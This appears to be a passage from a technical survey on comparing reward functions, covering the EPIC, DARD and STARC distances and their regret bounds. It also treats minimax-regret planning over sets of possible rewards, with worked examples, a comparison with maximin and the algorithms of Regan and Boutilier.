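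Any two distances that are both sound and complete are equivalent up to constant factors, because each is bounded above and below by multiples of the same worst-case loss. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. However, their conclusion concerns only which distances are zero and how fast distances shrink, and a constant factor can matter a good deal in practice.

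Completeness also doesn't imply that the proxy's *optimal* policy does badly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that learns to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A and has no regret. But if the true values are 1, 0.5 and 0, switching from B to C, as the agent prefers, loses half the range, so a complete distance has to be positive. A positive distance is useful if A may later become unavailable, since the agent would then go to C, the user's least favourite state. A planner who is sure that the environment won't change and can find an exact optimum may prefer a weaker notion of distance, such as Lazzati and Metelli's, which is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies.

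### EPIC and DARD

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced an earlier distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, which makes no use of the transition probabilities. It canonicalises by replacing r(s, a, s′) with

r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently from fixed distributions. This removes potential shaping. The EPIC distance is then √((1−ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonicalised rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

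The paper proves that the proxy's optimal policy has a regret of at most

16K‖r‖₂ × EPIC(r, r̂)/(1−γ),

where ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm of the true reward. The constant K describes coverage. At every time step, the probability of each transition under either reward's optimal policy must be at most K times its probability in the chosen distribution. If that distribution is uniform, K need be no larger than the number of states squared times the number of actions. With 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, this allows K = 4,096, and the distance is then multiplied by about 1.3 million times ‖r‖₂. The guarantee is real, but as a number it is useful only for minuscule distances or much better coverage.

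Skalse and colleagues extend this bound to any switch that doesn't lower the proxy return, but they also prove that EPIC is not sound, because of the factor ‖r‖₂. EPIC doesn't remove redistribution over next states, so a reward's norm can be large because of entries that don't affect any return.

As an extreme case, suppose we take a left/right reward that favours right, and its negative, multiply both by 1/1000, and then give both a reward of 1 for the impossible step from L to R. The shared entry dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to 0. Yet the two rewards still rank left and right in opposite orders, and following the wrong one loses the whole range of achievable returns. The EPIC bound still holds because that range is now tiny compared with ‖r‖₂. It limits the absolute loss, but not the loss as a share of what the planner could have earned.

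EPIC is not complete either. Suppose a reward function gives 1 or 0.1 for one action in one state, depending on which of two states comes next, and 0 for everything else. A second reward function swaps the values 1 and 0.1. Under any transition probabilities, both functions rank policies by how often the policies take that action and reach one of those two next states, but the EPIC distance between the functions is positive.

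EPIC's canonicalisation also evaluates the reward on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out that a reward function learned from data is unreliable on such transitions because they never occurred in training. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robotic arm, they found that when comparing learned rewards, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did.

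Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound for DARD, and one of DARD's terms can still involve impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues use this to construct an environment with three states in a fixed cycle where two rewards are equal on every possible transition but have a positive DARD distance.

Because EPIC doesn't depend on the environment, its bound applies even to an environment nobody has tried yet, provided that the coverage condition holds there. A STARC distance applies to one set of transition probabilities, so a planner who expects the environment to change has to recompute it. Skalse and colleagues don't regard this as a serious limitation, since the planner can use the transitions of the environment where the policy will run. But this works only if the planner can sample from that environment beforehand.

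### How closely the distances track regret

To compare these distances in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. Random rewards are nearly always perpendicular, so the researchers also took rewards at 16 evenly spaced steps between the members of each random pair. This gave 49,152 comparisons, with a spread of small and large distances. For each comparison they found the optimal policy for each reward, computed its regret under the other reward as a share of the range, and averaged the two results. They then correlated this average with 223 different measures, including these:

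| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| L2 distance between the raw rewards | 0.304 |
| Largest difference between raw entries | 0.333 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL and the L2 norm | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL and the L1 norm | 0.873 |

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Entry-by-entry distances do poorly, as the shaping example suggests, and STARC does best of the six. VAL also beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms that the researchers tried with both.

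The gap between STARC and the older distances is partly due to the choice of norm, however. DARD's canonicalisation reaches a correlation of 0.861 when it is combined with the L1 norm for normalising and an L1 distance that weights transitions by their probability. This is slightly better than STARC with the L2 norm. The highest correlation, 0.876, comes from a measure that isn't a STARC distance. It uses the same pair of norms and removes shaping but not redistribution. Weighting by probability gives impossible transitions no weight, which may remove much of the redistribution. Normalising is also essential. Without it, VAL has a correlation of only 0.14 to 0.17, which is worse than comparing the raw rewards.

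These are averages over problems generated at random by a single method. They involve only optimal policies, whereas the soundness theorem covers every switch between policies that doesn't lower the proxy return. A planner therefore can't infer from a correlation of 0.873 how large U is, or how bad the worst pair of rewards at a given distance can be.

A second experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its fingertip to a target. The state has 11 continuous dimensions and the action has 2, so Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances by sampling. They compared the standard reward with four others:

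| Compared reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same reward with random potential shaping | 0.897 |
| A reward with a second, less important target | 1.257 |
| A random reward | 1.378 |
| The negative of the standard reward | 1.706 |

The estimated distances are in the expected order, but their values are inaccurate. The estimate for shaping is 0.9, while the true distance is 0. The researchers attribute the inflated figures to sampling noise, which always adds to a sum of absolute values. That can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for the negated reward is below the exact distance of 2. Noise seems to pull both low and high estimates towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. The estimates may be good enough to rank candidate rewards, but a regret bound calculated from them would be meaningless.

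### Limits and recent uses

The STARC theorems assume finitely many states and actions. VAL is easy to approximate in larger or continuous environments, since it needs only sampled transitions and the estimated value of one fixed policy, but the guarantees don't automatically carry over.

The constants depend on the environment and can be bad. Suppose a one-step problem starts in state X with probability 0.001 and in state Y otherwise, with two actions in each. The true reward is 1 for the good action in X and 0 otherwise. The proxy adds a bonus of 0.01 for one action in Y. Under VAL and the L2 norm, the two rewards are about 0.01 apart. A planner could switch from a policy that takes the good action in X and forgoes the bonus to one that takes the bad action in X and collects the bonus. The proxy return would rise from 0.001 to about 0.01, while the true return would fall from its maximum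 to its minimum. U must therefore be at least about 100 here, even though the proxy's optimal policy has no regret.

Recent work has used these distances more often than it has replaced them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses STARC to study how errors in a model of human behaviour affect the inferred rewards. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward model to minimise an EPIC distance, rather than using the distance only to evaluate the finished model. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies how to compare rewards from few sampled transitions. It notes that computing EPIC's canonical form exactly requires the reward of every transition, which is feasible only in small environments.

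*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) benchmarks methods in which a language model writes reward code for simulated robots, trains policies on it and revises the code. For four methods on 14 tasks, it measures the EPIC distance from the best reward in each round to the benchmark's reference reward. On the ten manipulation tasks, the average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, against 0.65 for random rewards, so the generated rewards were clearly related to the reference. But a smaller distance did not predict a better benchmark score. The rank correlation was −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and +0.08 on the other four. Revision did not bring the manipulation rewards closer to the reference either. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10.

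This result is consistent with the EPIC theorem. Distances of 0.2 are far too large for the theorem's upper bound to rule out much, and the theorem concerns optimal policies, whereas each policy in the benchmark had a limited training budget. With limited training, a reward that is easy to learn from may produce a better policy than one closer to the reference. The result is still evidence against using a moderate EPIC distance to predict performance.

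All these comparisons need the true reward or a trusted substitute for it. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends reward distances for offline evaluation on datasets that contain the true rewards, where they avoid the need to train a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* acknowledges that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks.

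EPIC and STARC distances both satisfy the triangle inequality, which helps when the true reward is available but impractical to query often. Someone can query it enough to build a reference reward within, say, 0.05 of it, and then compare each learned reward with the reference. A learned reward within 0.1 of the reference is within 0.15 of the true reward. This still requires a way to establish the 0.05 bound, and if nobody can query the true reward at all, the distances give no bound on how far a learned reward is from it.

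## Minimax regret over a set of possible rewards

Even when nobody can query the true reward, the planner may know a set of rewards that contains it, such as the set defined by an interval for each entry. The planner can then look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret over that set.

### A game against an adversary

Write C for the feasible reward set, which we take to be closed and bounded. Regan and Boutilier build the criterion from R(f, r), the regret of a policy with occupancy f under the reward r:

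MR(f) = max over r in C of R(f, r),

MMR = min over f in F of MR(f).

MR(f) is the maximum regret of policy f, and MMR is the minimax regret of the set of feasible rewards. Regan and Boutilier describe this as a game in which the planner commits to a policy, then an adversary who has seen it picks the feasible reward that maximizes the policy's regret. The adversary is imaginary and represents the worst case.

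Regret compares a policy with the best one, so the adversary picks both a reward r and a rival policy g to maximize r·g − r·f. Regan and Boutilier observe that the rival is always optimal for the chosen reward, so the only rivals that matter are nondominated policies, meaning those that are optimal for some feasible reward.

Suppose the minimax regret is M and the planner adopts a policy that achieves it. That policy is M-optimal for every reward in C, meaning that no policy has a return more than M higher under that reward. The guarantee doesn't require probabilities or a best guess at the reward.

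In the left/right example, left and right both have a maximum regret of 4.5. Now let the planner go right with probability p. Regret is convex in r_R, so its maximum is at one end of the interval:

- If r_R = 0, the best return is 4.5 and the policy earns 4.5(1−p), so the regret is 4.5p.
- If r_R = 1, the best return is 9 and the policy earns 4.5(1−p) + 9p, so the regret is 4.5(1−p).

The larger of the two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at p = ½. The maximum regret is then 2.25, half that of either fixed choice.

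Mixing helps because maximum regret is a convex function of the occupancy measure. A mixture's maximum regret is never more than the weighted average of its components' maximum regrets, and it is less when, as here, the components do badly under different rewards.

However, the figure of 2.25 is an average over the coin toss. If r_R is 1 and the coin lands on left, that run has a regret of 4.5. The planner also has to follow the result of the toss. Once the coin has landed on left, going left has a maximum regret of 4.5, so a planner who redid the calculation at that point would want to toss again.

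No policy has a maximum regret below 2.25. Left has a regret of 0 if r_R is 0 and 4.5 if r_R is 1, and right has the reverse. If the two values of r_R are equally likely, left, right and any mixture of them all have an average regret of 2.25, so their regret must be at least 2.25 for one of the two values.

The same argument works in general, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. For any prior over C, the value of learning the reward is the average return of a planner who learns it before choosing a policy, minus the best average return of one who doesn't. The minimax regret M is the largest such value over all priors. In the example, the informed planner averages (4.5 + 9)/2 = 6.75 and the uninformed one 4.5, a difference of 2.25.

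### Comparison with maximin

Most work on robust planning uses maximin, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case return:

max over f in F of (min over r in C of r·f).

| Policy | Return if r_R = 0 | Return if r_R = 1 | Worst return | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Right | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Coin toss | 2.25 | 6.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

A maximin planner maximizes the worst-case return, so it goes left and is sure of 4.5, but it may fall 4.5 short of what was achievable. The coin toss guarantees a return of only 2.25, but it is the minimax regret choice because it minimizes the worst-case shortfall, which is also 2.25.

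The floor matters more when the decision-maker has to reach a fixed level of return. If a contract requires an expected return of at least 4, only policies that go left almost all the time are safe. Without such a threshold, the floor can be a poor guide. Regan and Boutilier argue that regret is more intuitive because it penalizes a policy only when another policy would have done better under the same reward.

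The two rules have a common origin in statistics. Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) recommended the action with the smallest maximum loss. Leonard Savage, reviewing the book in 1951, objected that Wald had confused two meanings of "loss". The rule is maximin if loss means negative income, and minimax regret if it means the shortfall from the best action available in the same circumstances. Savage found no serious justification for the income version, which he called ultra-pessimistic, and complained, among other things, that it can make evidence worthless.

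If the planner in the left/right example could learn r_R before choosing, the worst-case return would still be 4.5, because r_R might turn out to be 0. A maximin planner therefore sees no benefit in learning it. Under the regret criterion, the same information would reduce the minimax regret from 2.25 to 0.

Maximin is also sensitive to rewards that the planner can't influence. Suppose that the start state gives a reward of 10(1−r_R) instead of zero. Every policy collects this reward once, so it is irrelevant to where to go next. But the worst-case return of going left is still 4.5, at r_R = 1, while the return of going right becomes 10 − r_R, which is never below 9, so the maximin planner switches from left to right. Regrets don't change, because the added reward cancels when policies are compared. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) use the term *bonus invariance* for the requirement that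 a bonus nature gives whatever one does shouldn't change the choice, and note that Wald's maximin violates it.

Bonus invariance is one of several axioms for comparing rules for decisions without probabilities. This line of work goes back to Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951). Puppe and Schlag (2006) address the objection that maximin depends only on the state of the world with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. They show that Milnor's axioms for maximin lead to this behaviour only if the payoffs achievable in different states overlap. If some states always give lower payoffs than all the others, a rule that doesn't depend on those states can still satisfy the axioms. They find that the axioms for minimax regret depend on overlap in a similar way.

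Maximin can even fail to add any caution. Suppose the planner has a proxy r̂ and each entry may be wrong by up to δ, independently of the others. The worst reward for any policy is then the same one, with every entry lowered by δ. Because all policies have the same total occupancy, each loses exactly δ/(1−γ):

min over r in C of r·f = r̂·f − δ/(1−γ).

Subtracting the same amount from every policy leaves their order unchanged, so the maximin planner simply picks the proxy's own optimum. (If errors in different entries are linked, the penalty can vary between policies and the two choices may differ.)

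Minimax regret can give a different answer in the same situation. Take a one-step problem with two actions, proxy rewards of 0.1 and 0, and δ = 0.5. The first action's true reward is between −0.4 and 0.6, and the second's is between −0.5 and 0.5. Let q be the probability that the policy chooses the first action.

- The first action can be better by as much as 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which gives a regret of 1.1(1−q).
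- The second action can be better by as much as 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which gives a regret of 0.9q.

These are equal at q = 0.55, where both are 0.495. The proxy's optimum, q = 1, has a maximum regret of 0.9, so choosing q = 0.55 instead cuts the worst case by almost half. More generally, if the proxy puts the first action ahead by h, with h between 0 and 2δ, the best q is ½ + h/(4δ) and the maximum regret is δ − h²/(4δ). As h approaches 2δ, q approaches 1 and the regret approaches 0. When h exceeds 2δ, the proxy's errors are too small to reverse its ranking, and both rules choose the first action.

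In experiments on randomly generated MDPs, Regan and Boutilier found that policies chosen by minimax regret lost far less under the true reward than maximin policies did. Part of the difference may come from the questions put to a simulated user, since in some procedures the criterion also affected which question came next.

### Priors and percentiles

A planner with a prior over C can maximise expected return instead. In the left/right example, its choice then depends only on the mean of r_R. The planner always goes right if the mean is 0.51 and always goes left if it is 0.49. Either choice has a maximum regret of 4.5, so a small error in the prior's mean can lead to a regret of that size.

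However, minimax regret does not use information about which rewards are likely. If the planner has good reason to think that r_R is close to 0.9 but can't exclude other values, going right returns about 8.1 and the coin toss only about 6.3. Savage himself favored using probabilities. In the preface to the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistical schools that reject personal probability.

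Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion*, answer this criticism for systems that choose a product or configuration on a user's behalf. They accept that Bayesian methods are appropriate when someone can put probabilities on the user's possible preferences, but they argue for regret because this is often hard. A sensible prior has to cover a wide class of users, and computing with a distribution over whole utility functions requires approximations that undermine the theoretical advantages of Bayesian methods. Bounds on individual values are easier to obtain and to work with.

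They also point out that maximum regret bounds the expected loss under every prior on the set. The coin toss therefore has an expected regret of at most 2.25 under any belief about r_R. The converse does not hold, because a policy with a small expected regret can still be far from optimal for the actual user. Boutilier and colleagues remark that near-optimality in expectation is "cold comfort" to that user. They report that procurement clients wanted a guaranteed limit on the savings they might be missing, even when they were unlikely to be missing much.

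A uniform prior doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on how the planner lists the candidate rewards. If the candidates are r_R = 0 and r_R = 1, equal weights make left and right tie. If a second expert independently proposes r_R = 0 and the planner adds it as a third candidate, equal weights favour left. The minimax-regret policy stays the same because the feasible set hasn't changed. However, a planner who thinks the second expert's opinion should count as evidence has a reason to use probabilities.

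Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, propose criteria meant to balance optimistic and pessimistic views of the unknown parameters. Chen and Bowling, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, state the idea formally. Given a prior and a confidence level η, the planner chooses a policy and a threshold y, making y as high as possible subject to

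Pr[ V(π, r) ≥ y ] ≥ η.

Suppose r_R is uniform between 0 and 1. At η = 0.9, right's threshold is 0.9, since r_R exceeds 0.1 with probability 0.9. Left's threshold is 4.5, so the planner goes left. At η = 0.4, right's threshold is 5.4 and the planner goes right. The return then has a 40% chance of being at least 5.4, but the percentile approach does not limit how bad it can be in the remaining cases. Regan and Boutilier object that the approach is not fully Bayesian and does not provide bounds on performance.

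Finding the best percentile policy is NP-hard in general, but it is manageable if the unknown rewards follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Return is linear in the reward, so a policy's return is also Gaussian, with mean μ·f and variance fᵀΣf. Its threshold at level η is therefore

μ·f − z√(fᵀΣf),

where z is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability η. For η of at least ½, this is a concave function of f, and standard solvers can maximise it over the valid occupancy measures. The square root acts as a penalty for spending time where the reward is uncertain. Unlike the box of independent errors, it can differ between policies.

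Some criteria fall between the average and the worst case. Chen and Bowling score a policy by drawing N candidate models from the prior, keeping the k under which the policy does worst, and averaging its return over those k. This score is the expected return when k = N = 1 and is close to the worst case when k = 1 and N is large. In the left/right example with k = 1 and N = 2, left still scores 4.5, but right scores 9 × ⅓ = 3 because the smaller of two uniform draws averages ⅓.

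*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2016) gives each candidate probability distribution a weight between 0 and 1, with the most credible at 1, and minimises the largest weighted expected regret. New evidence raises the relative weight of distributions under which it was more likely. A single reward function can be treated as a distribution that assigns it probability 1. Suppose the candidates are r_R = 0 with weight 1 and r_R = 1 with weight 0.5. The planner then sets 4.5p equal to 0.5 × 4.5(1−p), which gives p = ⅓ and a weighted regret of 1.5. The actual regret is 1.5 if r_R = 0 and 3 if r_R = 1. In general, the regret under each reward is at most the minimax weighted regret divided by that reward's weight, so the guarantee is weaker for rewards with lower weights.

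### How a new option can reverse a ranking

A policy's maximum regret depends on which alternatives are available, because regret compares the policy with the best of them. Decision theorists call the set of alternatives the *menu*. Adding an option to the menu can reverse the maximum-regret ranking of two options already on it.

In a modified version of the left/right example, each step in L pays 0.4 and the agent can make only deterministic choices. Left is now worth 3.6, and right is still worth 9r_R. The modified example also has a third option, which leads to a new state that pays 2(1−r_R) at every step.

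| Option | Return if r_R = 0 | Return if r_R = 1 | Maximum regret, old menu | Maximum regret, new menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Right | 0 | 9 | 3.6 | 18 |
| New option | 18 | 0 | – | 9 |

By the regret criterion, right is better than left on the old menu but worse on the new one, although neither has changed. The ranking reverses because the new option raises the best achievable return at r_R = 0, where right does worst, from 3.6 to 18.

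Adding an option can change the planner's choice even if the planner doesn't choose the new option. In the example above, the planner would take the new option, with its maximum regret of 9. But suppose that the new state pays 0.8(1−r_R) instead. The new option is then worth 7.2 if r_R = 0, and the maximum regrets are 5.4 for left, 7.2 for right and 9 for the new option, so the planner switches from right to left.

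Randomising doesn't remove the effect. With left and right alone, the best mixture goes right with probability 0.6. If the new state has reward 0.5(1−r_R), the best mixture goes right with probability 0.5 and never uses the new option. Maximin avoids this problem because a policy's worst-case return doesn't depend on which other policies are available. A planner choosing between the two rules must therefore give up either bonus invariance or independence from the menu.

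Boutilier and colleagues concede this point and agree that regret is often too cautious. They reply that much of the criticism concerns regret as a theory of how people feel about their choices, whereas they use it to describe what a system doesn't know about its user. This changes the meaning of the regret values but doesn't remove the reversals.

Savage's 1951 review gives a more direct answer by treating minimax regret as a rule for groups. If the feasible rewards describe the views of different people who must adopt one policy together, the rule limits how much any of them has to give up. Adding an option that some members would like changes what they are giving up, so the group can reasonably reach a different compromise. This defence suits a planner who must serve many users with one policy, but it is less convincing when the set of rewards expresses uncertainty about a single user.

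Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats menu dependence as informative. In his axiomatic account, failures of independence of irrelevant alternatives identify a decision-maker as perceiving ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that a single probability distribution doesn't capture. On this view, a planner without a prior shouldn't expect to choose like one who has a prior.

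Halpern and Leung consider whether expired options should still count when computing regret. Suppose the planner chose left because of the option paying 0.8(1−r_R), and that option is withdrawn before anyone moves. If the planner drops it from the menu and recalculates, right becomes the better choice, whereas keeping it in the menu leaves the choice at left. They prove that keeping forgone options in the menu prevents such reversals when no new information arrives. When new information does arrive, keeping them is necessary but not sufficient to prevent reversals. They recommend regret as a practical rule and don't claim that people who choose differently are irrational.

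Any regret bound has some menu dependence. It guarantees that no *available* policy does better than the chosen one by more than M, which is a stronger claim when more policies are available. It therefore matters which actions the model includes, because an action that the decision-maker could never take can still raise the benchmark and distort the choice among the real ones.

### When the true reward lies outside the set

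The guarantee covers only rewards in C. If the true reward differs from some member of C by at most δ at every state-action pair, the planner can treat that member as a proxy. The chosen policy is M-optimal for it, so the basic bound with ε = M limits the true regret to

M + 2δ/(1−γ).

Suppose the true r_R is 1.2, just outside the interval from 0 to 1. The bound for the coin toss is 2.25 + 2 × 0.2/0.1 = 6.25. The actual regret is 10.8 − 7.65 = 3.15.

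A planner who suspects such an error can get a tighter regret bound by widening the set and solving again. If the interval for r_R is widened by 0.2 at each end, to between −0.2 and 1.2, the best policy is still the fair coin toss. Its maximum regret rises by 0.9 to 3.15, whereas the general correction would add 4.

The planner has no guarantee unless there is a limit on how far the true reward lies from the set. A small minimax regret is also not evidence that the set contains the true reward, because narrowing the set can lower minimax regret but never raise it. For example, if the planner mistakenly believes that r_R is between 0.6 and 1, going right has a maximum regret of 0 over that set, but it loses 4.5 if r_R is actually 0. A planner should therefore be as careful about excluding rewards as about choosing a policy, especially when the chosen policy would do badly under the excluded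 rewards.

### Rare disasters and expected return

Return and regret are averages over random outcomes, so a policy can have a small regret bound and still carry a small risk of a large loss. Suppose that in the original left/right example, with a reward of 0.5 per step in L, going right carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of an immediate accident with a reward of −1,000, after which the decision-maker continues to R as usual. This lowers the expected return of going right by 1, to between −1 and 8.

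The minimax-regret planner responds by going right with probability 0.39 instead of 0.5. Its maximum regret falls from 2.25 to about 2.14 even though the model now contains a possible disaster, because going right is now worth less in the case where the planner would have regretted missing it. Always going right even has zero regret if r_R is 1.

If −1,000 measures exactly how bad the accident is, including the decision-maker's attitude to risk, averaging treats it correctly. But people find it hard to put a number on a catastrophe. If the correct figure is −1,000,000, the expected loss from going right is 1,000 instead of 1. The planner can allow for this by including such rewards in C, but has to think of them first.

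Percentile criteria over uncertain rewards, such as Delage and Mannor's, don't solve the problem, because the return under each possible reward is still an average over chance. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016) take the quantile over chance outcomes instead, computing policies that optimise a quantile of the total reward in a known MDP. But a quantile can miss events rarer than its level. If r_R is 1, the 1% quantile for going right is 9, as if the accident couldn't happen. The average over the worst 1% of outcomes, known as conditional value at risk, is −91, which reflects the accident.

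The planner can also limit the accident's probability directly. The expected discounted number of visits to a dangerous state is linear in the occupancy measure, so the planner can cap it with one more linear constraint. If the cap allows an accident in at most 1 in 10,000 runs, the planner may go right with a probability of at most 0.1. The smallest maximum regret is then 3.15 when the comparison includes every policy, and about 0.21 when it includes only policies that respect the cap. The higher figure includes the reward lost by respecting the cap, so anyone quoting a bound for a constrained policy should state which comparison it uses.

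## Computing a minimax-regret policy

In the left/right example, the planner finds the minimax-regret policy by making two regrets equal. Larger problems need an algorithm, and the difficult step is finding the reward that maximizes a given policy's regret.

For a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the reward, so if linear inequalities define the feasible set of rewards, the maximum regret occurs at one of the set's corners. If each state-action pair has its own reward interval, n pairs give 2ⁿ corners. A problem with 10 states and 5 actions has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. Regan and Boutilier's server problem has 900 pairs and could have about 10²⁷¹ corners, which is too many to check.

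A simple search can also miss the worst corner. The adversary chooses both a reward and a rival policy. With either one fixed, a linear program finds the best choice of the other, so the planner can alternate between the two, as Regan and Boutilier tried in 2009. But suppose the policy goes right with probability 0.4 and the search starts at r_R = 0. The best rival then goes left, and the reward that gives this rival the largest advantage over the policy is again r_R = 0. The search stops at a regret of 1.8, although the regret at r_R = 1 is 2.7.

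Regan and Boutilier credit Xu and Mannor (2009) with proving that computing a minimax-regret policy for an imprecise-reward MDP is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in its size. This result concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are manageable. The difficulty lies in evaluating a policy's maximum regret. Maximum regret is a convex function of the occupancy measure, so standard methods could minimise it efficiently if they could evaluate it.

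### Two cases that a linear program can solve

Suppose that the planner has a short list of candidate rewards r₁, …, r_k, all with the same transitions. The planner first solves k ordinary planning problems to find the best return Vᵢ for each reward. The minimax-regret policy is then the solution of a linear program: over all valid occupancy measures f, minimise δ subject to

Vᵢ − rᵢ·f ≤ δ for every i.

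If the list is r_R = 0 and r_R = 1, the solution is the fair coin toss again, with δ = 2.25. Because regret is convex, this guarantee covers every weighted average of the listed rewards. The method relies on the candidates sharing the same transitions, because otherwise a policy has a different occupancy measure under each candidate and the problem is no longer linear.

Maximin is easy to compute even when the feasible set has very many corners. If the set contains every r with Ar ≤ b, a policy's worst return is the minimum of the linear function r·f over that set. The *dual* of this minimisation, a second linear program with the same optimal value, is to maximise −b·z subject to Aᵀz = −f and z ≥ 0. The planner can therefore maximise over f and z together in a single linear program. This doesn't work for regret, because the adversary then maximises a convex function instead of minimising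 a linear one.

### Adding constraints one at a time

Regan and Boutilier compute minimax regret by *constraint generation*. The full problem is a linear program with one constraint, r·g − r·f ≤ δ, for every feasible reward r and every rival policy g. Most of these constraints don't affect the answer, so the planner starts with few or none and adds only those that turn out to matter.

In each round, the planner first solves the *master program*, which minimises δ subject to the constraints collected so far, to get a policy and a value for δ. It then computes the policy's true maximum regret and the reward and rival that produce it. If this regret equals δ, no constraint is violated and the policy is optimal. Otherwise the planner adds the constraint for that reward and rival, which is the most violated one, and starts another round.

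In the left/right example, the procedure takes three rounds if it happens to start with left:

| Round | Probability of going right | Master value δ | True maximum regret | Worst reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | r_R = 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | r_R = 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | either |

The master value is a lower bound on the minimax regret because the master problem leaves out some constraints, and the current policy's true maximum regret is an upper bound. If the planner stops early, the gap between these bounds limits how far the current policy's maximum regret can be above the minimax regret. In 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, Regan and Boutilier found that this gap shrank very quickly in the early rounds.

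The master program is nearly as easy as ordinary planning. The second step uses a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its unknowns are the reward, the rival's value V(s) in each state, the value Q(s, a) of taking action a and then following the rival policy, and an indicator I(s, a) that is 1 if the rival takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. The key constraint is

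V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(1 − I(s, a)),

where M is a large constant. For the rival's chosen action, the last term vanishes and V(s) can't exceed Q(s, a). For the other actions, M is large enough to make the constraint irrelevant. The indicators can be restricted to 0 and 1 because, for any one reward, some policy that never randomises is optimal.

The exact method uses one indicator for each state-action pair, and its solving time grows faster than linearly with the number of states. Regan and Boutilier conclude that it is practical only for small MDPs, so they also try a *linear relaxation*, which lets the indicators take fractional values. The computed V may then include a fraction of M and be too high. But the reward in the solution is still feasible, so the planner can solve the ordinary planning problem for that reward and calculate the policy's actual regret under it.

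With the relaxation, the planner may miss the worst reward and stop too early. The master value is still a valid lower bound on the minimax regret, but it doesn't limit how much the policy could lose. The relaxed program's optimal value gives an upper bound on that loss, though the fractions of M can make it very loose. A planner who needs a firm guarantee can run the exact program on the final policy.

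In tests, the relaxation's relative error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%, and its error in the maximum regret of a given policy didn't grow with the size of the MDP. On the server problem, each minimax computation took under 3 seconds.

### Searching through policies instead of rewards

Computing a policy's maximum regret requires comparing it only with nondominated policies, so a planner with a complete list of them can avoid the mixed-integer program. For each policy g on the list, the planner solves a small linear program to find the feasible reward that gives g its largest advantage over the current policy f. The largest of these advantages is f's maximum regret.

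Regan and Boutilier tested this approach in 2010 on random MDPs with 3 to 7 states and 5 actions, and it took roughly a tenth as long as the mixed-integer method. They also tried Xu and Mannor's alternative, which combines all the small programs into one large linear program by taking their duals. That took more than 100 seconds when there were more than 1,000 nondominated policies, and even MDPs this small can have more than that when every reward varies independently.

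The remaining task is to build the list. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm, *πWitness*, adapts a method for planning when the decision-maker can't observe the state directly. It begins with the optimal policy for an arbitrary feasible reward and then tests small changes to each policy on the list:

1. Take a policy from the list, a state s and an action a. Consider taking a once in s and then following the policy as before.
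2. Solve a linear program to look for a feasible reward under which this change gives a higher return than every policy on the list.
3. If there is such a reward, compute its optimal policy and add that to the list. Then repeat the search with the longer list.

The process ends when no change to any listed policy passes the test. In the left/right example, a planner who starts with left tests the change to right, finds that right's value is 4.5 higher when r_R = 1, and adds right to the list. No further change passes the test, so the process ends there.

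The list is then complete. If a nondominated policy were missing, there would be a feasible reward for which no listed policy was optimal. By a standard result on policy improvement, some one-step change to the best listed policy for that reward would give a higher return than any policy on the list, so the algorithm wouldn't have stopped.

The running time is polynomial in the number of states, actions, reward constraints and nondominated policies. This doesn't contradict NP-hardness, because the number of nondominated policies can itself be exponential. It depends heavily on the *dimension* of the reward, meaning the number of separate unknown values that determine it. Regan and Boutilier described each of 64 states by six yes/no attributes and made the reward a sum of terms for one to four of them, with two unknown values per attribute. The averages over 20 random problems of each kind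 were:

| Reward dimension | Nondominated policies | πWitness running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

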